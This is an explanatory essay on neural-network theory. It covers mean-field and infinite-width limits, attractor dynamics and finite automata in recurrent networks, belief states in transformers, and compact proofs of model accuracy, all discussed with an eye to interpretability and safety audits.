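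Vaintrob and Hänni use a more careful version of this construction, which they call cloning, to prove a theorem about which functions infinitely wide networks can learn. They replace every neuron of a small network with a large group of near-copies. A neuron in the next layer then needs the right total weight from each group, but the weights can otherwise stay random. In the example, an XOR neuron has 1,000 incoming weights but needs only four correct group totals, so 996 directions are free. The random parts have little effect because they multiply only the tiny differences between neurons in the same group. With Vaintrob and Hänni's scaling, the random part of a single weight would be around 0.03, about eight times as large as the 0.004 that carries the signal. Inspecting the weights one by one would therefore show mostly noise, even though the group totals implement the circuit.

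The construction proves that a mean-field description can represent a circuit of this kind, but not that a trained network arranges itself in the same way. Vaintrob reports seeing roughly this correspondence between neurons and gates in networks that learned XOR, but describes the finding only informally. In July 2026, PIRAMID listed recovering a known circuit's gates from a trained network as one of its future tests. The word "job" is also a simplification, because the full theory describes a neuron by its response to every input, and these responses can vary continuously instead of falling into a few types. Some mechanisms may depend on a single specialised neuron that has no copies, in which case the theory's basic assumption fails. A later section covers this problem.

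### Many circuits in one network

A language model does many tasks. Vaintrob conjectures that a large network consists of many small circuits, each simple enough that the network's width is practically infinite by comparison. In this picture, the circuits are independent except that they share the network's resources. One of these is the total size of the weights, which training often limits by penalising large weights, a practice called regularisation. If a hundred equally demanding circuits share a fixed total of squared weight, each gets one per cent of it, and so is regularised much more strongly than it would be alone.

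This could matter for the choice between the two limits, because mean-field scaling corresponds to strong regularisation and lazy scaling to weak regularisation. Vaintrob expects that a network with lazy scaling can contain many circuits that each behave as if they had mean-field scaling. If so, mean-field mechanisms could appear in networks whose overall scaling seems to rule them out.

The worked example comes from *A tale of three theories* (Vaintrob, 2026). The input is a list of 3,072 numbers, two or three of which are 1 and the rest 0, with a little random noise added to each. The network has to remove the noise, but its hidden layer has only 1,024 neurons, so it has to store several input positions on the same neurons, which researchers call superposition. Vaintrob adjusted the loss so that the network could not do well by always answering 0, the correct answer for nearly every position.

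After training, the weights into the hidden layer formed separate clusters, one around 0 and others around 1.5 and −1.5. A comparison network with the same number of weights, but more hidden neurons than inputs, formed similar clusters. Its weights settled almost exactly on five values, while those in the network with superposition were scattered around the centre of each cluster. Vaintrob attributes the scatter to overlap between positions. The network would do best if the 3,072 positions used mutually perpendicular directions, but a layer of 1,024 neurons allows only 1,024 such directions. The pattern of positive, negative and zero weights therefore looks random, some positions overlap more than others, and each overlap pushes the weights slightly off centre.

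In the comments on *Mean field sequence*, Vaintrob describes the positions as independent theories that affect one another only through a "mass term", the physicist's name for a penalty on squared size. This is because the other positions add errors of random sign to each position's signal. The errors cancel on average, but their squares add up and grow with the weights. Interference therefore acts like extra regularisation, as the conjecture requires.

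This supports the conjecture only in part. The theory predicts Gaussian scatter within each cluster in a suitable limit. The central cluster looked roughly Gaussian, but the outer ones seemed to split into two types of point. Vaintrob suspects that the network was too small and that the theory misses some structure, but the post does not derive the prediction, so readers cannot check this explanation. All the "circuits" in the example also do the same trivial job. A stronger test would be to train a more interesting circuit alone, with the extra regularisation that the theory predicts, and see whether its neurons match those of the same circuit in a shared network. Vaintrob leaves the notion of a shared resource deliberately vague and does not expect the conjecture to be complete, partly because lazy and mean-field behaviour can interact within one mechanism.

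### Interpretability by scale

If a network does consist of nearly independent parts, an analyst needs to know which details are safe to ignore. In *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026) propose identifying them with renormalisation, a set of methods that physicists use to describe the same system at different levels of detail. Each step averages out the finest details and adjusts the remaining quantities so that the coarser description still predicts measurements correctly. Physicists call the quantities that grow in importance over many steps "relevant" and those that fade "irrelevant".

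The method would start from a network's features, a measure of scale, and a behaviour to preserve within a stated error. It would return a smaller set of features, ranked by relevance, and a bound on the influence of everything left out. The XOR circuit above is a simple case. The average response of each group of 250 neurons is a coarse feature, and the differences within a group are fine detail. When all the weights from a group are equal, differences that leave its average unchanged have no effect on the next layer. Greenspan and colleagues want a similar result for real networks, showing that no disturbance confined to the irrelevant directions can change a given behaviour by more than a known amount. Such a bound would limit how much dangerous behaviour could arise from details that an auditor had ignored.

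This is a research agenda, and its central property is unproven for realistic networks. Physical systems have a natural scale, such as distance or energy. Greenspan and colleagues have several candidates for a scale in networks, including the length of text and the strength of a kernel's components, but they do not know how these relate. They expect rigorous results first in toy models. Their title refers to worst-case guarantees, but in a footnote they explain that they consider a probabilistic bound reasonably achievable and a strict bound on every ignored component an ideal. The difference matters for safety because a rare trigger for harmful behaviour could fall within the small probability that a probabilistic bound leaves open.

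Some early evidence suggests that one can rank directions by relevance. PIRAMID computed the neural tangent kernel of finite, trained networks and examined its strongest components. In Gemma-3-270M, a small language model, these components matched grammatical features more closely than did the directions in which the model's responses vary most. In networks that had learned modular addition, deleting the corresponding weight directions reduced accuracy far more than deleting the same number of random ones. These tests show that the top-ranked directions matter, but a guarantee would also need a bound on the effect of all the others.

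## The view that discrete states are stable points of continuous dynamics

Both views so far need a great many neurons. Researchers who treat networks as dynamical systems start instead from how a network's internal state changes over time, and their approach can work with a single neuron. On their view, a network holds discrete information much as a light switch does. The switch can pass through every position between up and down, but a spring pushes it to one end or the other if it is released halfway. The two ends are attractors because the switch returns to them after a small disturbance.

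The clearest cases are recurrent networks, which read a sequence one symbol at a time. Such a network keeps a list of numbers, the state vector h, as its only record of what it has read. Each new symbol x updates the state by the same rule,

hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, xₜ)

and a second function turns the state into an output.

### One neuron that stores one bit

Take a network with one neuron, whose state changes at each step by

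h → tanh(2h)

where tanh is an S-shaped function that squeezes every number into the range from −1 to 1. A state that starts at 0.5 moves to 0.76, 0.91 and 0.95, and settles at about 0.96. One that starts at −0.2 moves to −0.38, −0.64 and −0.86, and settles at −0.96. The rule also leaves 0 unchanged, but a state of 0.01 roughly doubles at each step to 0.02, 0.04 and 0.08, and eventually reaches 0.96 too.

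Near such a fixed point, each step multiplies a small error by the slope of the rule. At 0.96 and −0.96 the slope is about 0.17, so an error of 0.01 shrinks to 0.0017 after one step and 0.0003 after two. At 0 the slope is 2, so small errors double. The neuron therefore has two stable states, separated by 0, and can store one bit.

An input u turns this into the flip-flop memory from the first section:

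h → tanh(2h + u)

Suppose the state is −0.96. A "write 1" symbol with u = 3 moves the state to 0.80, and it then settles at 0.96 and stays there for any number of "ignore" symbols with u = 0. A weaker pulse with u = 1 moves the state only to −0.72, and it then falls back to −0.96. The neuron maps a continuous range of pulse strengths to two outcomes.

This needs both strong feedback and a nonlinear rule. With a weight of 0.5 instead of 2, the only fixed point is 0 and the memory fades. A linear rule can't have two separate stable points, because if it leaves two points unchanged, it also leaves every point on the line between them unchanged. A state on that line stays wherever noise pushes it, so small errors add up. *Metric Automata Theory* also stresses nonlinear updates. It explains that Mamba, a popular sequence model with a linear state update, fails on parity because it has no suitable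 arrangement of states for the task at finite precision.

### Finding the fixed points of a trained network

Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, turned this picture into a method for networks that nobody designed by hand. They wrote the network as a differential equation, dx/dt = F(x), where x lists the activities of all its neurons, and defined

q(x) = ½ |F(x)|²

which is zero wherever the state stands still. The method has four steps:

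1. Run the trained network on its task and record the states it passes through.
2. Starting from many of these states, move downhill on q until the speed is zero (a fixed point) or very small (a slow point).
3. Near each point, replace F by its linear approximation, which is a matrix of slopes.
4. Compute the eigenvalues of this matrix. Where an eigenvalue has a negative real part, disturbances in the corresponding direction die away. Where it is positive, they grow.

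Minimising q finds both a network's attractors and its saddles, which are fixed points that attract the state from most directions and repel it along a few. Running the network would find only the attractors.

Sussillo and Barak trained a network of 1,000 neurons to act as three flip-flops, so it had to hold any of eight combinations of bits. A search from 600 starting states found 26 fixed points. Eight were attractors, one for each combination. Another 16 were saddles with one unstable direction, and the last two had four unstable directions and no obvious function. To test the saddles' role, Sussillo and Barak changed one bit with pulses of increasing strength. As the pulses grew stronger, the state came closer to a saddle before it returned to its original attractor, until a strong enough pulse carried it past the saddle to the new attractor. The saddle corresponds to the point 0 in the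 one-neuron memory.

This describes a mechanism, and is much shorter than a list of a million weights. The method also distinguishes discrete memory from continuous memory. Sussillo and Barak trained a network of 100 neurons to average the last two pulses, which could be any size. The network formed a two-dimensional sheet of slow points instead of separate attractors. The state drifted along this sheet so slowly that they had to simulate 1,000 seconds to trace the drift, compared with about 30 seconds for a normal trial.

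Slow points matter for discrete tasks too. A bit that takes 1,000 steps to drift away looks permanent in a 30-step test, but it can still be lost because the flip-flop task allows any number of "ignore" symbols. The search also starts from states that the network visited during normal operation, so it may miss attractors that only rare inputs can reach, which are particularly important to find in a safety audit.

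### Casey's theorem

A finite automaton, or finite-state machine, has a finite set of states and a rule that gives the next state for each combination of current state and input symbol. For example, the machine for running parity has two states, "even" and "odd". An input of 1 switches the state, and an input of 0 leaves it unchanged. Regular languages are the sets of strings that finite automata can recognise.

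Casey (1996), in *The Dynamics of Discrete-Time Computation, with Application to Recurrent Neural Networks*, proved that a recurrent network that runs a finite automaton must organise its state space to mimic the smallest automaton for the task. *DTRNN based on sigmoid units*, part of an online text on recurrent networks, gives a more exact condition for networks that run the automaton robustly. Each state of the automaton must have its own closed region of the state space. These regions can't overlap, and each must have a nonempty interior, meaning that it contains at least a small ball.

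Suppose that noise can push the network's state by up to ε in any direction at every step, and that the network must still never make a mistake. Every point within ε of a state the network reaches must then lead to correct answers, so the region representing each automaton state contains a ball of radius ε. Two of these regions can't share a point, because any two states of the smallest automaton require different answers after some continuation of the input, and the shared point would have to produce both.

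For the one-neuron memory, the regions can be h ≥ 0.44 and h ≤ −0.44. The rule moves a state of 0.44 to about 0.71, so a push of up to 0.26 can't take it out of its region. The memory therefore keeps its bit indefinitely, even with a push of this size at every step.

Attractors follow from the same argument. In the parity machine, an input of 0 must map the "even" region into itself, so during a long run of 0s a state that starts there stays there and approaches an attractor. A long run of 1s must move the state back and forth between the "even" and "odd" regions, so an attractor can be a cycle as well as a point.

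Casey's theorem derives part of the mechanism from the task alone, so it applies to networks of any width, however they were trained. It does not determine where the regions lie, which neurons distinguish them or whether training will produce them. Oliva and Lago-Fernández (2020) provide some evidence that training can produce them in *Stability of Internal States in Recurrent Neural Networks Trained on Regular Languages*. When they added a little noise to the activation function during training, the neurons moved towards its flat ends, where disturbances shrink. The network's states formed clusters that resembled the states of a finite automaton, with stable and deterministic transitions.

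### How much noise a memory can survive

Casey also stated the corollary that noisy networks carrying out algorithmic computations can do no more than finite automata. The original proof assumed that a bounded, closed space has room for only finitely many separate regions. Maass and Orponen (1998), in *On the Effect of Analog Noise in Discrete-Time Analog Computations*, pointed out that this is false, since the intervals from 1/3 to 1/2, from 1/5 to 1/4, from 1/7 to 1/6 and so on all fit between 0 and 1. Casey published a repaired proof in *Correction to Proof That Recurrent Neural Networks Can Robustly Recognize Only Regular Languages* (1998). The conclusion is plausible because the noise has a fixed size. With noise of up to 0.1 in either direction, each region is at least 0.2 wide, so at most ten fit between −1 and 1.

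Maass and Orponen proved more generally that a network with almost any smooth kind of noise, however weak, can recognise only regular languages, even if it only has to be right with a probability that exceeds ½ by a fixed margin. Without noise it could recognise other languages too, because a single real number has infinitely many digits in which to store information. They also proved that for every regular language over two symbols, some recurrent network recognises it without errors, provided that no disturbance from the noise exceeds a certain size.

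The bound on the noise is essential. Gaussian noise is usually small but has no upper limit. Maass and Sontag (1999) showed in *Analog Neural Nets with Gaussian or Other Common Noise Distribution…* that for any network with such noise there is a number r such that whether the network accepts a string of at least r symbols depends only on the last r. Such a network can recognise strings that end with 0 but not strings that begin with 0. It also cannot compute parity, which depends on every bit, or implement a flip-flop, whose last write command may lie arbitrarily far back.

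The proof uses the fact that, whatever state the network is in, Gaussian noise gives it some small chance c of landing in a state drawn from one common distribution. Each step therefore has probability c of erasing all trace of the past, and after r steps the difference that two histories make to the network's state has shrunk to at most (1 − c)ʳ of its original size. Once this factor is below 2ε, no network can distinguish the histories with a reliability of ½ + ε. For 90 per cent reliability, this happens after 224 symbols if c = 0.001 and after about 223,000 if c is one in a million.

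In the one-neuron memory, if Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 is added after every step, noise large enough to move the state from 0.96 past 0 occurs about once in a million steps. The bit very likely survives a thousand steps, but after many millions its value is nearly random. Maass and Sontag's result therefore rules out perfect memory over unlimited lengths but allows very long memory in practice. Rounding errors in a computer's arithmetic are bounded, so an ordinary software network is closer to the case of bounded noise, where attractors can hold a bit indefinitely.

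Some recurrent networks compute without using attractors as storage. In a 2001 chapter, Wiles, Blair and Bodén described networks that learned languages no finite automaton can process, and compared the networks' dynamics to winding up a spring in one dimension and unwinding it in another. To check that a string has as many b's as a's, for example, a network could halve its distance to an attractor at each a and double its distance from a repelling point at each b. After 50 a's, the distance has shrunk by a factor of about 10¹⁵, so even slight noise would obscure the count. Because of this limit, which is consistent with Maass and Orponen's theorem, such a network can generalise to longer strings than it saw in training, but not to arbitrarily long ones.

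### How training builds a finite automaton

Van Rossem and Saxe (2025), in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, studied how gradient descent produces discrete states, since none of these theorems concerns learning. Their task was streaming parity, where the network reads the bits one at a time. Every bit affects the answer, so the network doesn't have to learn which bits matter, but the string can have any length. They trained a network with one recurrent layer of 100 ReLU neurons, starting from small random weights and using no regularisation, on all strings of up to ten bits (about 2,000 strings). The trained network solved the task on strings of 10,000 bits.

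To see how, they recorded the network's state after every training string, and treated two states as the same if they were closer than one per cent of the states' typical spread. At first there were only a few states, which then spread out into a complete tree with a separate state for each string. This amounts to memorising the answers. Around the time the training error reached zero, states began to merge, until every transition led to a state that already existed. The network had become a finite automaton, and its error fell suddenly at all string lengths at once. The automaton had many more than two states, but a standard algorithm for removing redundant states reduced it to the two-state parity machine.

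Van Rossem and Saxe explain the merging by continuity. Two nearby states produce similar outputs. If two strings require the same answers from then on, and the network already gets one of them right, it can reduce its error on the other by moving the second state towards the first. To calculate the effect, they considered a single pair of nearby states, replaced the rest of the network by smooth functions that training can adjust freely, and treated training as gradient flow. The outcome depends on

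A = D − M · r · S

Here D is the squared distance between the two states at the start, and M is the number of continuations in the training data. The factor r compares how fast the states and the outputs learn, and S measures how steeply the outputs initially change from one state to the other. If the two strings require the same output after every continuation, the squared distance between their states ends at A, or at zero if A is negative. With D = 0.04, r = 1 and S = 0.01, two continuations give a final squared distance of 0.02. Ten continuations make A negative, so the states merge. If even one continuation requires different outputs, the states stay apart.

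The experiments support several consequences of this calculation. All 103,460 pairs of states that merged agreed on every future output. Smaller initial weights and more training data both made merging more likely, since the first reduces D and the second increases M. The boundary was sharp. On one side the network fitted its training set but performed at chance on strings of 100 bits, and on the other it got them all right. The calculation also explains the redundant states. The states of short strings start further apart than those of long strings, so they often fail to merge, but the automaton works correctly without those mergers.

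The theory gives an unusually direct prediction of whether a network learns a discrete task, but it is incomplete. The merging condition contains an unknown constant that depends on the architecture, so the theory predicts the direction in which data and initial weights affect merging, but not where the boundary lies. Some pairs of states that the theory predicted would merge did not, perhaps because they never came close enough for the calculation to apply. In the simplest version, equivalent states only approach each other, whereas in the experiment many first moved apart. Van Rossem and Saxe reproduced this initial separation with a larger system of nine variables, in which learning proceeds at different speeds for the two states. They found similar behaviour on randomly generated automata with up to seven states. A later section discusses whether differential equations also predict sudden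 learning in other networks.

### When the right internal state is a belief

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, fit this view less easily because they have no single state vector that each symbol updates. Instead, they use attention to retrieve information from earlier text, which can cause memory errors (discussed in a later section). Van Rossem and Saxe trained a small transformer on modular subtraction and found merging in its attention patterns but not in its hidden states.

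Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, give a reason to expect something other than a few stable points. They generated training data from hidden Markov models, which move at random between a finite number of hidden states and emit a token at each move. A network that predicts the next token sees only the tokens. The best it can do is to keep a belief, meaning a probability for each hidden state, and revise it by Bayes' rule. If the row vector b holds the current belief, and the matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ the probabilities of emitting token x and moving from each state to each other state, the new belief is

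b′ = b T⁽ˣ⁾ / (b T⁽ˣ⁾ 1)

where 1 is a column of ones, so that the denominator makes the probabilities add up to one.

One of their examples repeats a pattern of a 0, a 1 and a random bit. An observer who starts anywhere in the pattern has these beliefs about what comes next:

| Tokens seen so far | The fixed 0 | The fixed 1 | The random bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 |
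| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The next token is equally likely to be 0 or 1 after either "1, 0" or "0, 1", but the beliefs differ because they imply different probabilities for later tokens.

With three hidden states, every belief is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty. For a process named Mess3, the possible beliefs form a fractal, an infinitely detailed pattern inside the triangle. Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on this process and looked for the fractal in its residual stream, the list of numbers that each layer receives and adds to. A linear map from the stream's 64 dimensions to the triangle recovered the fractal, even when they fitted the map on 20 per cent of the inputs and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the map sent every point to the centre, so the pattern wasn't an artefact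 of the fitting.

A second process repeatedly emits two random bits and then their XOR. An observer can hold 36 different beliefs about its hidden state, many of which give the same prediction for the next token. Distances between the transformer's representations closely matched distances between the beliefs (R² = 0.95), but matched distances between next-token predictions much less well (R² = 0.31). The beliefs were spread across several layers, while for Mess3 they could be read from the last layer.

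These results limit the attractor view but do not refute it. If the tokens always reveal the hidden state, every belief is at a corner of the simplex, and a finite set of stable points is enough. In Mess3 the observer remains uncertain, and a network that moved each belief to the nearest corner would lose information that improves its predictions. The correct solution is therefore continuous even though the hidden states are discrete. However, a linear map shows only that the beliefs are present in the network, not how the network computes them.

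Later work has started on that question. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) argues that attention can't carry out the ideal update exactly as the formula prescribes, and gives a theory of how the architecture changes it. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) studies interacting agents and describes factored representations, in which a transformer keeps a separate belief about each part of the process. For two agents with three hidden states each, a full joint belief requires eight independent numbers, while two separate beliefs require only four. Both papers rely on knowing the true process. Nobody knows the process that generates ordinary text, so the method can't yet predict which geometry to look for in a large language model.

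### Many tasks in one recurrent network

Most of these networks learned a single task. *A theory of multi-task computation and task selection* (Marschall, Clark and Litwin-Kumar, 2026) combines attractors with mean-field theory to describe a recurrent network that holds many tasks. Its weight matrix is a sum of P parts, one per task. Each part alone would produce simple dynamics in a few dimensions, such as two stable points or a steady oscillation. The directions for different tasks are random, so they are almost perpendicular when the number of neurons N is large.

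Even so, the tasks interfere because they share the neurons' nonlinearity, and making the network wider doesn't help. In a simplified case, each task has one variable and a feedback strength s, and its activity grows as long as s·g is greater than 1, where g is the average slope of the neurons' activation function. The slope is 1 when the network is quiet and falls as activity pushes neurons towards their limits. With a single task of strength 2, activity grows until g has fallen to ½. A second task of strength 1.5 could store a bit on its own, but here its feedback is only 0.75, so its activity dies out. In one simulation by Marschall and colleagues, an oscillating task removed both stable points of another task in this way.

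When the number of tasks P grows in proportion to the number of neurons N, the small overlaps between tasks add up. Beyond a critical ratio P/N, no task dominates and the activity fluctuates chaotically. Modestly strengthening one task's connections can then select that task and restore its attractors or oscillation. When the increase is just enough to select the task, single neurons still fluctuate chaotically, but the fluctuations average out in the task's own variables. This is a concrete version of Vaintrob's idea that circuits in one network compete for shared resources, although the resource here is the slope g and Vaintrob proposed the total size of the weights.

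Marschall and colleagues constructed their networks rather than training them, and reviewers questioned whether the activity is chaotic and whether inputs could switch between tasks. The paper acknowledges that its rule that only one task can dominate depends on assuming Gaussian weights. Sussillo and Barak's trained network held three independent bits in the same 1,000 neurons, so training can find connections that avoid this competition.

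## The view that each trained network must be examined on its own

A developer deciding whether to release a model has one set of weights to judge. The views so far mostly concern whole classes of networks, such as very wide ones or those that run a finite automaton despite noise. Some AI safety researchers argue that knowing about a class does not tell the developer enough about one member of it. Their argument has three steps:

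1. Safety decisions are about a particular trained network.
2. Networks with the same architecture, data and training procedure can still work differently inside.
3. Statistics over such networks therefore don't settle what this one does.

The aims of mechanistic interpretability show why the particular network matters. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) want to monitor AI systems for signs of dangerous reasoning, edit their weights, and predict how they will act in untested situations. They define understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to reach some other practical goal. Their main method is reverse engineering, which involves splitting the network into parts, proposing what each part does, and testing the proposal. They admit that the field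 is still far from most of its goals. Even splitting the network into parts is difficult, because single neurons often respond to several unrelated things.

Learning mechanics does not try to meet this standard. In a review, Chan called it less ambitious than even the moderate versions of interpretability, with "no hope to understand the algorithms learned by any particular network". In the comments on another essay, *The paper that killed deep learning theory* (2026), Chan added that the field had lowered its ambitions so far that it had become uninteresting. Simon and colleagues accept that the theory has this limit but disagree that it makes the work uninteresting. They reply that a theory that described everything would be like a map the size of the world. They see learning mechanics as the physics of deep learning and interpretability as its biology.

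The second step of the argument is weaker than the first, because two networks can have different weights but the same mechanism. For example, swapping two neurons along with their connections rearranges the weights and changes nothing else. Simon and colleagues cite many experiments in which networks with different random starts, widths or even architectures developed similar internal representations, which became more alike as the networks' size and performance increased. But they note that nobody knows how far this convergence extends, and that it depends heavily on how one measures similarity.

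The argument for examining each trained network is strong only for properties that change from one training run to the next. If a theory showed that 99 in 100 networks trained in a certain way are harmless, a developer would still have to find out whether theirs was harmless. But if a property came out the same in every sufficiently wide network, as the density of neurons does in the mean-field limit, the theory would establish that property for all of them.

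### A guarantee for one network

Analysing a single network can yield a proof about that network's accuracy, which an average over networks cannot provide. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal, Chan and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each network had a single attention layer and a different random start. On average, the networks got 99.92 per cent of the 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs right.

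The group then took one network apart and found that its attention layer gives larger numbers more weight and copies the numbers it attends to into the output. On average across the networks, a number gets about 3.4 times as much weight as a number one smaller. For the input 12, 49, 7, 50, the 50 gets about 77 per cent of the weight and the 49 gets nearly all the rest. For 49, 49, 49, 50, the 50 still gets 53 per cent. A direct route from the last number to the output bypasses the attention layer but has little effect.

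A compact proof turns such a description into a guaranteed lower bound on the network's accuracy. It consists of a program that computes the bound from the network's weights and a mathematical argument that the bound never exceeds the true accuracy, whatever the weights are. If the description is wrong, the bound is low but still valid. The proof's length is roughly the number of arithmetic operations the program needs.

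The simplest program runs the network on every input. This requires no understanding of the network and gives the exact accuracy, but the number of inputs soon becomes unmanageable. A language model with 50,000 possible tokens has about 10⁴⁷ ten-token inputs.

A shorter proof uses the fact that attention forms a weighted average, so a mixture of wrong numbers can do no more harm than the worst of them alone. The program therefore only has to check inputs that contain the largest number, the last number and at most one other. Still shorter proofs avoid checking all these combinations. Because attention rises steadily with the size of a number, they can treat all sufficiently small numbers as a group and assume the worst case for the whole group. Gross and colleagues built 102 proof strategies in all. These are some of the results, averaged over the 151 networks:

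| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Operations, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 99.92% | 140 trillion |
| Check one kind of wrong number at a time | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Group the small numbers | 70.2% | 2 million |
| Group them, with cheaper approximations of attention and the direct route | 61.0% | 2 million |
| Group them, without a correction for combining parts | 34.9% | 2 million |

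Some short proofs guaranteed an accuracy of only about 0.0003 per cent, far less than the 1.6 per cent expected from random guessing. The networks were just as accurate as before, but the guarantees were weaker because the shorter proofs used worst-case assumptions for everything they left unchecked.

Suppose two parts of a network add points to the right answer. When the largest number is 20, the first part adds 0 points and the second adds 10. When it is 30, the first adds 10 and the second adds 0. The total is always 10, but a proof that takes the worst case of each part separately guarantees only 0, because it combines worst cases that never occur on the same input. The correction in the table reduces this underestimate by moving the predictable share of one part's contribution into the other before taking worst cases. It doubled the guaranteed accuracy for about the same number of operations.

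The guarantee also measures how good the description is. Some proofs treat the attention scores as depending only on the size of each number. Among proofs of the same kind, the bound tended to be tighter for networks that fitted this simplification better, but the fit explained only about 41 per cent of the variation even for the kind with the clearest trend. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore presents compact proofs as a way to grade the accuracy and simplicity of mechanistic explanations produced by any method.

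Small errors are the main obstacle to using the method on larger networks. A hundred errors of 0.01 with random signs typically add up to about 0.1, but a proof that can't rule out the worst case has to allow for a total error of 1. When Gross and colleagues simplified each matrix behind the attention scores separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee useless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up across layers. One remedy they suggest is to replace worst-case bounds with arguments about typical errors. The analysis would then use averages again, but over errors inside one network instead of over many networks.

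The experiment only partly supports the argument for studying networks individually. The group worked out the mechanism in one network and then found it in the other 150. A good theory of typical networks might have supplied that description, at least for this task. But the group still had to derive each network's guarantee from that network's own weights. The method also needs a formal definition of success, which is easy to give for "output the largest number" and much harder for "do no harm". And the networks were tiny, with no hidden layers apart from attention.

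### What the theory takes from the data

Another objection to mean-field theory is that it takes the distribution of the data as given. This objection would apply even if every network trained on a task ended up with the same mechanism. The theory's equations have the same form for English text as for random symbols, so they do not by themselves explain what makes text learnable or why a network trained on it should learn grammar. Many of the simple rules from infinite-width theory, such as μP's rules for learning rates, hardly depend on the data.

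A 2016 experiment by Zhang and colleagues, which Chan recounts in *The paper that killed deep learning theory*, shows that generalisation depends heavily on the data. Networks that could learn to classify photographs could also memorise photographs with random labels, and this took only 1.5 to 3.5 times as long. Networks trained on the true labels did well on new photographs, while those trained on random labels could do no better than chance. The architecture and training method were the same in both cases, so an explanation of generalisation that refers only to them can't account for the difference.

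One reader of Chan's *Quick Paper Review* concluded that the field needs a theory of data, because sophisticated theories of learning have had so little success with large language models. Chan doubted this because generalisation also depends on the learner (a rock learns nothing from any amount of data), and because the failure of one kind of theory is no evidence that another will succeed.

Vaintrob replies in *Generalization and infinite width* (2026) that mean-field theory does depend on what the data contain. In the lazy limit, the kernel depends on the training inputs but not on their labels, so it is the same whether the labels follow a parity rule or are random. In the mean-field limit, the labels also affect the hidden layers, and the number of different roles neurons can have depends on the training data and not on the width. Vaintrob expects two models that predict the same data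 well to learn similar circuits, though this is a heuristic and not a theorem. If it holds, the mechanism of an infinite network would be evidence about that of a finite one.

The reply answers the claim that the theory ignores the data, but someone still has to describe the data before the equations can be solved. A description of modular addition takes one line, but nobody can write down a complete description of ordinary text. PIRAMID has set up a separate team under Ari Brill to work on this problem. According to Greenspan, the team will build artificial datasets with a known structure, on which researchers can test theories and interpretability tools.

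### Idealised models and real networks

If Vaintrob and Greenspan are right that every interpretation relies on an idealised model, then even researchers who want to study only real networks need such models. The compact proofs, for example, relied on the idealisation "attend to the largest number and copy it". None of the 151 networks followed it exactly, which partly explains the gap between the guaranteed and the true accuracy. On this view, theory can supply candidate mechanisms even if it can't confirm that a particular network uses them.

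Vaintrob also thinks critics expect too much of an unfinished theory. In the comments on *The paper that killed deep learning theory*, Vaintrob compared the field's position to that of early twentieth-century physicists trying to explain the sun. They could calculate the spectrum of hydrogen and had several useful limiting cases. None of these explained the sun, but giving up on them would have been a mistake. Chan objected that by the 1930s physicists already knew what the sun was made of and had a good idea of where its energy came from, while learning theory has only rudimentary answers to the corresponding questions about how training produces capable systems. Vaintrob accepted the historical corrections. Chan wants more investment in theory, but expects a new approach to offer either a clear new insight or striking experimental results.

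Vaintrob concedes in the same discussion that a mean-field network is not guaranteed to learn the same mechanism as a real one. An auditor would therefore have to check the prediction against the weights. The prediction could still save a great deal of work, because testing a proposed mechanism is much easier than finding one from scratch.

### Three tests for a continuous model

How much a continuous model can contribute to such an audit depends on three tests.

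To identify the mechanism, the model should predict the network's internal steps before anyone has looked inside, and the weights should then confirm them. A compact proof would be a strict check, because a predicted mechanism that yields a guarantee close to the true accuracy explains nearly all of the network's success. Some tasks, including modular addition, allow more than one mechanism. A model that narrows these to a short list is still useful, because an auditor then only has to find out which one the network uses.

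**Does the theory predict when a new mechanism will form?** If a mechanism forms late in training, a safety test on an earlier version of the network may be a poor guide to the final one. Sharkey and colleagues list predicting when a model will learn specific abilities as one of the field's aims. To pass, a theory must use quantities known in advance to calculate the training step, or the number of examples, at which the mechanism forms, rather than fit a curve afterward.

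**Does it find the exceptional input?** If one of the 151 networks found the largest number in every input except 3, 1, 4, 1, for which it answered 0, it would be wrong on one input in 16.8 million, and its average loss and the overall distribution of its weights could look normal. Vaintrob's estimate of how well a finite sample of neurons reproduces the infinite network holds only "on almost all inputs", so it allows for such an exception. The proof that guarantees 95.3 per cent accuracy could also miss this error, because it leaves about 790,000 inputs undecided. A continuous model passes this test only if it can be used to find where the typical answer fails, or to prove that it never does.

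## Can infinitely wide networks learn Boolean functions from few examples?

A Boolean function assigns an output to each of the 2ᵈ strings of d bits. For 50 bits that is about 10¹⁵ strings, so a learner can see only a tiny fraction of them. "Few examples" here means a polynomial number, one that grows no faster than a fixed power of d. Whether an infinitely wide network can learn from so few depends on which infinite-width limit one takes. In the lazy limit, it can't learn parities in which the number of relevant bits grows with d. In the mean-field limit, the Bayesian posterior learns every function that a reasonably small network can compute, but gradient descent may take infeasibly long to find the same solution.

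### Why a fixed kernel needs so many examples

A lazy network trained on the inputs x₁ to xₙ makes predictions of the form

f(x) = c₁K(x, x₁) + … + cₙK(x, xₙ)

The correct answers affect only the n coefficients, so every function the network could learn lies in a space of at most n dimensions. The training inputs determine this space regardless of the answers.

This space is too small for parities. Write each bit as +1 or −1, so that the parity of k bits is their product. Any two different parities are orthogonal, which means that their product averages zero over all inputs. For example, x₁x₂ times x₂x₃ is x₁x₃, which is +1 as often as −1. If there are M such parities, a space of n dimensions captures on average at most a fraction n/M of each. The mean squared error, averaged over the M parities, is then at least

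1 − n/M

while a network that always answers 0 has an error of 1.

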